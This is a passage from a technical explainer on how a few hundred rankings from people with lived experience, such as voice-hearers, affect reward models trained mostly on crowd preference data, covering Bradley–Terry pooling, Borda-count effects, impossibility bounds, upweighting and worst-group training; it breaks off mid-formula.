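# Small preference datasets from people with lived experience in reward models trained mostly on crowd data

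## How rankings become a reward model, and where a small group enters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements so that the answers people prefer get higher scores, then use the scores to train a language model like those behind chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgements come from general annotators (contractors, paid crowd workers and members of the public who vote on a website). Some prompts concern situations that few of these annotators have been in, such as living with psychosis or speaking a dialect that employers look down on. People in these situations could rank answers too, but they are few and hard to recruit, and a project that finds them typically ends up with a few hundred rankings. The effect of those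 rankings depends first on how a ranking gets into a model.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 language model to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked several machine-written answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The reward model learns from these comparisons.

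The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 which, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still underlies the most common way of training a reward model. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

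Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next adjustment narrows A's lead. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

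The formula doesn't include who made each judgement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the idealised assumption behind this, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If seven people in ten prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is lowest when A scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than B. The same gap is best whether the other three were wavering or all belong to one group whose members would choose B every time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so a model that learns from the average will be direct with everybody.

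Once the reward model is ready, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

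### From 300 rankings to 1,800 comparisons

Ranking several answers at once saves labour because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between six and 36 comparisons. With four answers per ranking, 300 rankings yield 1,800 comparisons.

The six comparisons from one ranking of four answers provide less information than six independent judgements would. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so four answers allow only 24 orderings, while six independent judgements would allow 64 combinations. All six comparisons also come from one person reading one prompt on one occasion. This dependence caused a problem for OpenAI's researchers. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning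 that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and dividing that ranking's loss by the number of pairs.

With a small dataset, the same dependence makes measurements look more exact than they are. If a reward model correctly predicts 70% of a group's comparisons, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way with 1,800 independent comparisons, and about five with 300. The true margin probably lies between those, and it could be wider still if the 300 rankings came from 30 people who did ten each.

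### How large the crowd is

Crowd data here means comparisons from annotators who were not recruited for their experience of the subject. These datasets vary widely in size. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released a set from the chip company NVIDIA, with more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger one, Community Alignment, collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public votes between two answers. Arena, a commercial site that works the same way, has gathered far more votes and reported a total of over 82 million in June (Arena, 2026). Only a fraction of those are public, and the latest release, analysed in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal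 equilibrium learning* (2026), covers April to July 2025. Some training sets are too large for any team of annotators to produce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million, with language models doing most of the checking.

| Crowd data | Size | Share of the pool that 1,800 added comparisons would make up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
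| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 samples | 4.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Arena, latest public release | 135,634 votes | 1.3% | *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 0.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| compar:IA, February 2026 | 250,000 votes | 0.7% | *compar:IA* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 training set | 26 million pairs | 0.007% | Liu and colleagues |
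| Arena, all votes | over 82 million | 0.002% | Arena |

These shares are high estimates of the group's weight. A developer who follows OpenAI and divides each ranking's loss by its number of pairs would count 300 rankings as 300 comparisons, and the group's share in the smallest of these pools would fall from 4.3% to 0.7%. Nobody outside the companies can calculate these shares for the leading commercial models. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models is unknown.

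Some members of any affected group are presumably in the crowd already, but on Arena nobody can identify them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that the votes are anonymous and that the language of the prompt is the only clue to who cast them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) observes that Arena's voters chose both to use the site and to vote, so they do not represent the public. Paid annotation can lose the minority view in a different way. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This is a sensible defence against careless work, but if one annotator in five disagreed because of lived experience, it would also remove that person's judgement.

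### What people with lived experience might add

A lived-experience dataset consists of comparisons or rankings by members of an affected group, meaning people who live with the condition or situation that the prompts concern. An invented example shows what such a dataset might contain that crowd data do not. A man who hears voices tells a chatbot that his voice started on him again this morning, that it is calling him useless, and that he has work at nine. In one possible response, the *referral reply*, the chatbot expresses sympathy, warns that hearing voices can be a sign of serious illness, and urges him to contact a doctor or a crisis line at once. In the other, the *coping reply*, the chatbot agrees that this is a rotten start to the day and asks whether the voice is saying anything new. It suggests wearing headphones on the journey or telling the voice that it can have ten minutes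 in the evening, and it tells him who to ring if the voice begins to give orders.

A crowd worker with a minute to decide and instructions to put safety first may well choose the referral reply. Someone who has heard the same voice for fifteen years may recognise an ordinary bad morning. They may have received the referral reply dozens of times, from people as well as machines, and learned to stop mentioning the voice to anyone who gives it. The InstructGPT researchers described the general problem in 2022, noting that their contractors had not written the prompts and could only guess from the text what the user had meant. Members of the affected group also have to guess what this man means, but their experience puts them in a better position to do so.

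Lived experience is different from expertise. The specialist annotators behind HelpSteer3-Preference qualified through a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in a language. A psychiatrist would pass such a test without ever having received the referral reply. The group's choice is not necessarily correct, however. Some voice-hearers would pick the referral reply, perhaps because they remember a first episode in which nobody pressed them to get help, and a preference for the coping reply does not show that it is clinically safe.

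The group's knowledge can reach the reward model only if the group is shown both the kind of reply it prefers and the kind it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if the language model hardly ever produces the religious answer, no comparison will contain it and the rankings can't reveal the preference. When the researchers sampled four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Three hundred rankings of four slightly different referral replies would mostly record which wording the group prefers.

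### Four uses for the same rankings

The simplest way to use the group's comparisons is to add them to the crowd data, count each one once, and train a single reward model. The shares in the table then describe the dataset as a whole, but the group's share can differ by subject. If the crowd data contain no prompts about hearing voices, the group supplies every comparison on that subject. The crowd data still affect how the reward model scores those replies, because it will carry over what it learned from related prompts, such as those about depression or chest pain, where raters usually preferred the reply that told the user to see a doctor.

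A developer who thinks the group's share is too small can upweight its comparisons by multiplying the loss on each one by some number w greater than one. To give 1,800 comparisons the same total weight as HelpSteer3-Preference, w would have to be about 22. To match the Skywork training set, it would have to exceed 14,000. Upweighting adds no information, and it increases the weight of unreliable rankings, such as those somebody made while tired, by the same factor.

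Pooling and upweighting both give one score for everyone. A group-conditioned reward model gives a score r(x, A, g) that depends on which group g is judging, so the coping reply can win for voice-hearers and lose for the crowd. Developers can build one as a separate model for the group, as a shared model with a separate output layer for each group, or by including the group's name in the input. They will often start from a global reward model, already trained on broad crowd data, because 300 rankings are too few to teach a model what a good answer looks like in general. The drawback is that somebody has to decide, when the chatbot is in use, whose scores apply to the person typing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had already suggested both upweighting and group conditioning: the labellers of a minority group might count for more where a text affects that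 group disproportionately, and models might take on the preferences of particular groups. It added that it would be hard to decide which groups to represent and how their members could opt out.

The remaining option is to keep the rankings out of the pooled training data and use them as a separate evaluator: a test set, a panel of people or a second model that checks what the first one does. A few hundred rankings may be enough to show that a reward model prefers the referral reply nine times out of ten, even if they could barely change the model in training. But the same ranking can't be used for both training and testing, because a model's success on comparisons it trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Anyone who wants to train on some of the rankings and test on the rest should divide them by person. OpenAI did something similar when it kept each user's prompts either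 entirely in the training set or entirely out of it.

### Three different questions about success

When a developer reports that one of these things worked, they may mean that the reward model now predicts the group's choices better. The usual measure is group accuracy, the share of the group's held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would average 50%.

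A more accurate reward model does not guarantee that the policy will behave differently. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork models, compared 31 open reward models and found that raising accuracy on the best-known benchmark from about 80% to over 90% brought no consistent gain on seven newer ones. They also cite several studies in which benchmark accuracy was weakly or even inversely related to how well the reward model worked in use. In the example, a reward model might rank the coping reply first whenever one appears, but the policy might almost never write one, because it started out writing referral replies and is penalized for drifting from its starting behavior.

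Or it could mean that members of the group find the new answers better, which only they can say. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested similar questions separately in *PLURAL*, a study of national values. They used language models to turn survey answers from 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons, and ran their tests on five of the countries. First, they identified a respondent's country from the comparisons 78% of the time, where chance was 20%. Next, they trained a separate policy for each country with DPO and measured how far its answers were from that country's known cultural profile. The error was up to 27.7% lower than with strong alternatives. Finally, they showed answers to 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged those from the newly trained policies more representative of their country's values. These evaluators had to say which answer was more typical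 of values commonly held in their country, not which one they wanted for themselves. A voice-hearer could likewise say which reply most voice-hearers would choose and still want the other one.

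## Mathematical results on pooling a small group with a large crowd

When a developer pools a group's comparisons with crowd data, the reward model learns an average of the two groups' choices, weighted by how many comparisons each supplied. This follows from the loss in a few lines. Call the referral reply A and the coping reply B, and let d be A's lead in score, r(x, A) − r(x, B). If people compare the two replies n times and choose A k times, the total loss is

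loss = −k log σ(d) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is nσ(d) − k, which is zero when σ(d) = k/n. Training therefore moves d until the predicted probability of A equals the fraction of comparisons that A won. If the group supplies a share η of the comparisons and chooses A with probability p_group, while the crowd chooses A with probability p_crowd, that fraction is

σ(d) = (1 − η) p_crowd + η p_group

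Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the same result for any number of groups.

### 300 comparisons against 100,000

Suppose the crowd compares a referral reply with a coping reply 100,000 times and chooses the referral reply 70% of the time. A group of voice-hearers adds 300 comparisons and chooses the coping reply 80% of the time. The referral reply has now won 70,060 of 100,300 comparisons, so its predicted probability of being chosen falls from 0.700 to 0.6985. If the group instead ranked four replies 300 times and the developer counted all six comparisons in each ranking, or 1,800 in total, the probability would still be 0.691.

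The outcome changes if most of the crowd's comparisons are about something else. If only 500 of them are on this kind of pair, the referral reply wins 410 of the 800 pooled comparisons, or 0.5125. If none are, the score depends only on the group's comparisons.

The last column of the table shows what a policy might do with these scores. In theory, the best policy writes each reply with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The column is for a policy that can write only these two replies and starts out writing them equally often, with β set to 0.2.

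| Crowd comparisons on this kind of pair | Group share | Predicted probability of the referral reply | Its lead in score | How often the policy writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, before the group is added | 0% | 0.7000 | 0.85 | 98.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.6985 | 0.84 | 98.5% |
| 500 | 37.5% | 0.5125 | 0.05 | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.2000 | −1.39 | 0.1% |

Although only 70% of the raters prefer one kind of answer, the policy gives it almost every time. In their survey of this area, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak penalty lets small differences in score have large effects of this kind. Group accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not by how much, so it stays at 20% in the first three rows and jumps to 80% in the last. The jump happens when the crowd's comparisons on this kind of pair fall below 450.

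Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Doing so with the 800 comparisons in the third row would turn a 410 to 390 split into a unanimous preference for the referral reply.

### Which comparisons count as the same kind

The small group's share of the whole dataset matters less than its share of the comparisons that the reward model treats as alike. The model takes only the text as input, so if the crowd and the group judge the same two replies to the same prompt, it has to treat their judgements alike, however large the model is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was.

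When the group and the crowd judge different prompts, the effect of pooling depends on the model's features, the numbers into which a language model converts a prompt and a reply. In the simplest reward models, the score is a weighted sum of these features, so one reply's lead over another depends only on the features in which they differ. If two replies differ in a single feature, whether the reply urges the user to see a doctor, then one weight sets the lead for prompts about voices, depression and chest pain alike. The group's 300 comparisons about voices then go into the same average as the crowd's 100,000 comparisons about chest pain.

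A second feature can let the model fit both groups' choices if it is present only when a reply urges someone who describes a familiar complaint to see a doctor. Training can keep the first weight at 0.85, as the crowd prefers, and set the second to −2.23. The referral reply then scores 0.85 higher than the other reply on chest pain and 1.39 lower on voices. Whether this happens in a real model depends on whether its features represent details like the man's remark that the voice had started on him again, and on whether training continues long enough to use them.

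If the model can't fit every kind of pair, training prioritizes common pairs over rare ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest match the model can make to the observed choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. An error on a pair with 100,000 comparisons counts about 333 times as much as the same error on a pair with 300.

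Pukdee and colleagues also tested how far comparisons on one subject carry over to another. They trained a weighted sum of features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four versions on general-purpose instructions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave an accuracy of 82%, while training on either of two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74% to 75%. This suggests that comparisons carry over a good deal, though incompletely, between subjects, but it is not evidence about human preferences because another reward model supplied the test labels. The last row of the table leaves out the influence of crowd judgements on other subjects, so it is a best case for the group.

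A reward model built as a weighted sum can score B above A even when every annotator prefers A, because the same weights also have to fit other pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Ge and colleagues. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found a reweighted loss that prevents it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

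Chakraborty and colleagues turn the average into a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward model must fit a group. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. They also assume that the model can reproduce both the group's choice probabilities and the pooled average exactly. Let θ be the list of weights that pooled training arrives at, and θ_group the list that would result from unlimited comparisons by the group alone. The distance between the two, which they call the reward mismatch, satisfies

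‖θ − θ_group‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

η is again the group's share, and D is the maximum length, as a vector, of the feature list for any prompt and answer. ε measures how unusual the group is. With two groups, it is the difference between their probabilities of choosing A, which is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the example. With more than two, it is the group's distance from some reference group minus the largest distance of any other group from that reference group. The bound applies only if ε is positive, so the group has to be an outlier.

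In the example, the numerator ε(1 − η) is 0.5 × 0.997, or 0.4985, which is the distance between the pooled probability of 0.6985 and the group's own 0.2. The numerator therefore restates the averaging result. The denominator converts a difference in probabilities into a difference in weights, using the fact that a probability can change by at most 4D per unit change in the weights. Because the logistic function's slope never exceeds one quarter, D/2 could replace 4D, which would make the lower bound on the mismatch eight times as high. With D equal to 1, the published formula gives a mismatch of at least 0.125 in the example, whereas calculating directly from the scores gives at least 1.11.

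The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result extends this to the policy. They score a policy by the average reward it earns under the group's own reward model, minus the penalty for drifting. The alignment gap is the difference between the best score any policy could get and the score of the policy trained on the pooled model. They state that

alignment gap ≥ (λ / 64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

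Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features, and it is zero if some combination of features never varies. L is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer. The proof squares the reward mismatch, so the printed ε(1 − η) should be ε²(1 − η)², which lowers this factor from about 0.50 to 0.25 in the example. Even without this correction, the bound is close to zero for a real language model, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability, which makes L enormous. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the guaranteed gap grows as the group becomes more unusual and as its share shrinks.

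"Impossibility" here means that a pooled model with one set of scores for everybody cannot exactly match a group that differs from the rest. It cannot exactly match the crowd either, because 300 dissenting comparisons move the scores very slightly away from what the crowd alone would have produced. The model can still pick the answer that most people in both groups want. If the crowd chose the coping reply 60% of the time and the group chose it 80% of the time, the bound would be positive, but the pooled model would still put the coping reply first.

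The theorem also compares the pooled model with an ideal that a small dataset can't provide. Even for a single kind of pair, 300 comparisons can be used to estimate the group's choices only to within about five percentage points. A developer deciding whether to add those comparisons would want to compare the pooled model with one trained on the crowd alone, and by that measure pooling helps the group, though only by 0.0015. The theorem doesn't rule out models with a separate score for each group, and Chakraborty and colleagues go on to train such models and a policy that favours whichever group is worst off.

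### Many answers and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two possible answers, pooled training ranks them by their Borda count, a measure also used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

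Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted probability of winning equals its actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

The Borda count uses only the order in which people rank answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another. In the invented example below, 80% of raters come from the crowd and 20% from the group, and everyone always picks the reply that is worth more to them. A third reply, the *evasive reply*, doesn't address the voice and wishes the man a good day at work.

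| Reply | Value to each crowd member | Value to each group member | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| Coping | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Evasive | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.10 |

The crowd only slightly prefers the referral reply to the coping reply, while the group finds the referral reply worthless and the coping reply excellent. The coping reply has the highest average value, but the referral reply gets the highest score. Raising the coping reply's value to the group from 10 to 1,000 would not change the Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few users who need them.

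This is not always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and a developer cannot check that a value of 1,000 is sincere. They prove that no method can reliably recover average value from comparisons alone. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which shows where annotators disagree. It detected the conflict when they trained it on roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. A conflict that appears in only 300 of 100,300 comparisons would be hard to detect this way, because the model still learns from comparisons that don't identify the annotator.

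Keeping track of who made each comparison would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between two strongly opposed camps. Under fairly mild conditions, two per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. A lived-experience dataset made of rankings contains several comparisons from each person, but the developer loses this advantage by pooling them without recording which ones came from the same person.

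The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the sample. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the ordinary loss follows the majority on any single pair, and that Borda-like behaviour appears only when training adds up losses across many answers. Suppose the language model in the example had produced four near-identical evasive replies instead of one. Everybody prefers the coping reply to all four, so its Borda count would rise to 0.84, while the referral reply's would stay at 0.80. The coping reply would then win, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

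Other theorists would replace the rule altogether. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares alignment methods by how far, in the worst case, they can fall short of the highest possible average value. Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee. It drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. If people mistakenly choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, the highest possible average value is at most about 2.34 times what this method achieves.

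That guarantee does little for a small group. When one answer beats every other by majority, unpenalised Nash learning gives that answer every time. With 500 crowd comparisons against the group's 300, the referral reply wins 51.25% of the time, so the man who hears voices would never get the coping reply. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to match a group's influence to its share of the population. This would be fairer to a minority of 20% than to one of 0.3%.

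### When groups report strategically

Everyone in the example has answered honestly so far, but the Borda count gives people a reason not to, as Siththaranjan and colleagues observe. In the version with four evasive replies, the crowd could restore the referral reply to first place by pretending to like the coping reply least.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a related method that earlier researchers proposed for the ethical decisions of driverless cars. The method represents each person's preferences as a vector of weights and averages the vectors. They consider a majority and a minority, assume that the members within each group all agree, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree.

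If everyone reports honestly, the minority wins disputes less often than its share of the population. Suppose the minority makes up 20% and its vector is at right angles to the majority's, so the groups disagree on half of all choices. Averaging turns the joint vector only 14 degrees towards the minority's, so the minority wins 14/90, or about 16%, of the disputes. If the two groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, it wins only 6%.

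If groups report strategically, the minority can lose all influence, because the majority can offset any vector the minority reports by exaggerating in the opposite direction until the average equals the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome in which neither group would gain by changing its report, every disagreement is settled in the majority's favor. Such an equilibrium exists if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. For a minority of 20% the limit is about 165 degrees, so the result applies unless the groups have almost opposite preferences.

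Strategic reporting makes little difference to a group that supplies 300 of 100,300 comparisons. By the same calculation, with vectors at right angles, the group would win about 0.2% of disputes if everyone reported honestly and none if everyone reported strategically. The crowd is also unlikely to report strategically. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, but each member would have to know the direction of the average and the relative size of the groups. Paid annotators seldom know either. The result matters more when organised groups of similar size negotiate over one model.

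Averaging comparisons also differs from averaging vectors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models built as weighted sums. If every person always picks the answer they prefer and supplies the same share of the labels on every kind of question, pooled training has the same average effect as choosing one annotator at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying in such a lottery, and someone from a 20% minority is chosen 20% of the time.

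This is a much better result for minorities than Feffer and colleagues found, but it holds only if the finished model chooses between answers with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A policy trained hard to maximize the scores gives the leading answer nearly every time, as in the first table, so the minority's 20% largely disappears.

Individuals may be able to do more damage than groups if a developer estimates each annotator's preferences separately before combining them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that under this approach one strategic annotator can, in the worst case, ruin the policy by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average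 value, where k is the number of annotators.

As a compromise, they take the median of the annotators' estimated weights for each feature and make a cautious allowance for error. Under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies, annotators then have little to gain from lying. But Feffer and colleagues point out that in their two-group setting, the majority wins every dispute under this kind of median, even when everyone is honest. Thirty voice-hearers among several thousand crowd workers would have less influence with the median than with a simple average.

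## Mathematical results on weighting, worst-group training and shared features

A developer who upweights the group's comparisons by a factor w trains the reward model on the following loss, where the lead is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

loss = Σ_crowd −log σ(lead) + w × Σ_group −log σ(lead)

Training still ends at an average, but each group comparison now counts w times. For a single kind of pair, the predicted probability of the referral reply becomes

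σ(d) = (n_crowd p_crowd + w n_group p_group) / (n_crowd + w n_group)

In the example, the crowd chose the referral reply in 70% of 100,000 comparisons, and the voice-hearers chose it in 20% of 300. If each voice-hearer comparison has weight w, the two replies tie when 70,000 + 60w is half of 100,000 + 300w, so w is about 222. The group's 300 comparisons then count as much as 66,667 from the crowd, or 40% of the total weight. The table shows the effect of other weights under the same two-reply policy.

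| Weight on each group comparison | Group's share of the total weight | Predicted probability of the referral reply | How often the policy writes it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.70 | 98.5% | 100,300 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.63 | 94% | 15,600 |
| 222 | 40% | 0.50 | 50% | 1,860 |
| 333 | 50% | 0.45 | 27% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.33 | 2.5% | 530 |

The weight needed for a tie depends on how many crowd comparisons are of the same kind. With 500 such comparisons instead of 100,000, a weight of 1.11 produces a tie, and a weight of 222 would give the group 99% of the total. Applying one weight to a whole lived-experience dataset will therefore probably overrule the crowd on some subjects and have little effect on others.

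### Noise and memorisation

The last column of the table is (Σw)²/Σw², where the sums run over all comparisons. It gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would produce an equally precise average. At a weight of 222 it falls from 100,300 to about 1,860, because so much depends on 300 judgements. The margin of error on the predicted probability grows from 0.3 percentage points to 1.8. Because the policy exaggerates small differences in score, it could write the referral reply anywhere from 41% to 59% of the time, depending on which 300 comparisons the developer collected. If 30 people supplied ten comparisons each, one person's answers would count as much as 2,222 crowd comparisons.

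Memorisation is a separate problem. A large network can fit a comparison by learning a general pattern, such as that a familiar voice seldom calls for a referral, or by memorising the wording of one reply. With a weight of 222, a mistake on one group comparison adds as much to the training loss as the same mistake on 222 crowd comparisons, so training strongly favours fitting that comparison, even if the judgement was a slip.

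The developer could repeat the group's comparisons instead of weighting them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset. In practice, each update uses a small random batch. With weighting, a batch of 64 comparisons from the example has an 83% chance of containing none from the group. When it contains one, that comparison makes up 78% of the batch's weight and pulls the model sharply in its direction. With repetition, about 26 of the 64 comparisons in each batch come from the group.

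Li and colleagues measure this unevenness with the sum of p²/q over the groups, where q is a group's natural share of the data and p is the share the developer wants it to have. For the example, that is 0.4²/0.003 + 0.6²/0.997, or about 54, which is also the factor by which the effective sample size fell. They tested this on a translation model with 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the update sizes was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with repetition. Repetition also taught the model Romanian faster, but when they paired Romanian with French and repeated the Romanian data heavily, the model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. To avoid this, they repeated the scarce language heavily at first and then returned to its natural share. Compared with natural shares throughout, this raised translation scores for the scarcest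 languages by 3.1 points and lowered them for the most common ones by 0.2.

Repetition may be riskier for reward models than for translation. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes reward models that memorised so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. Copying each group comparison 222 times would mean 222 passes through the group's data for every pass through the crowd's. Weighting avoids this because it uses each comparison only once, but many training programs cap the size of a single update, which would remove part of the weight.

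### When weights stop working

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that weights work in large networks at all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights between the two classes ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time.

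The shape of the loss explains why weighting matters less as a model's leads grow. Once a model gets a comparison right by a large lead, its loss is roughly e^(−lead), so multiplying the loss by 222 is the same as subtracting log 222, or 5.4 points, from the lead. That is a large change when leads are about one point. But a network that fits all its training data can keep reducing the loss by increasing every lead, and 5.4 points hardly matter when leads reach 100.

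The effect of weighting fades only if the network can fit every judgement. It can't do so when the crowd and the group disagree about the same two replies, as in the table, so in that case the weight keeps its full effect however long training lasts. In real datasets most pairs get only a few judgements, so a large network may be able to fit nearly all of them.

Even so, the finding is not a strong objection to upweighting a reward model. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually stop after three or four passes over the data, but the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle. Reward models are normally trained for far fewer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that one pass is common practice, though several recent projects got strong results with two or more. A weight of 222 is within the range Byrd and Lipton tested,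 so it should still have a considerable effect after one pass. That effect would depend on when training stops, and nobody chooses the stopping point with the group in mind.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result and worked out its limits. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and found the same early effect and decline. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that weighting worked well in models too small to fit all their training data. On two image datasets, these weighted models had error rates of about 26% on their worst group, while unweighted models of any size did about as badly as guessing, or worse. A reward model that trains only a final layer of 768 parameters is similarly limited, since it could not fit all of 100,300 noisy comparisons.

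Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights, which stops the leads from growing indefinitely, restored some of the effect of weighting. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead replaces the usual loss with one that falls more slowly, as a power of the lead. Multiplying that loss by 222 is like dividing the lead by a constant, which changes the lead by the same proportion whether it is 100 points or one. Weighted networks did significantly better with this loss than with the usual one, even when they fitted all their training data.

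Byrd and Lipton also found that removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set changed the trained network, and that weighting could not undo the change. For a group with 300 comparisons, this suggests that collecting 300 more would have a larger effect than doubling the weight on the existing ones.

### Choosing the weight by the worst-off group

In worst-group training, the losses determine the weight. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO and similar methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons. The name of their method, group robust preference optimization, is worth spelling out, because the abbreviation GRPO more often means group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm. The objective is

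min over π, max over α, of Σ_g α_g L_g(π)

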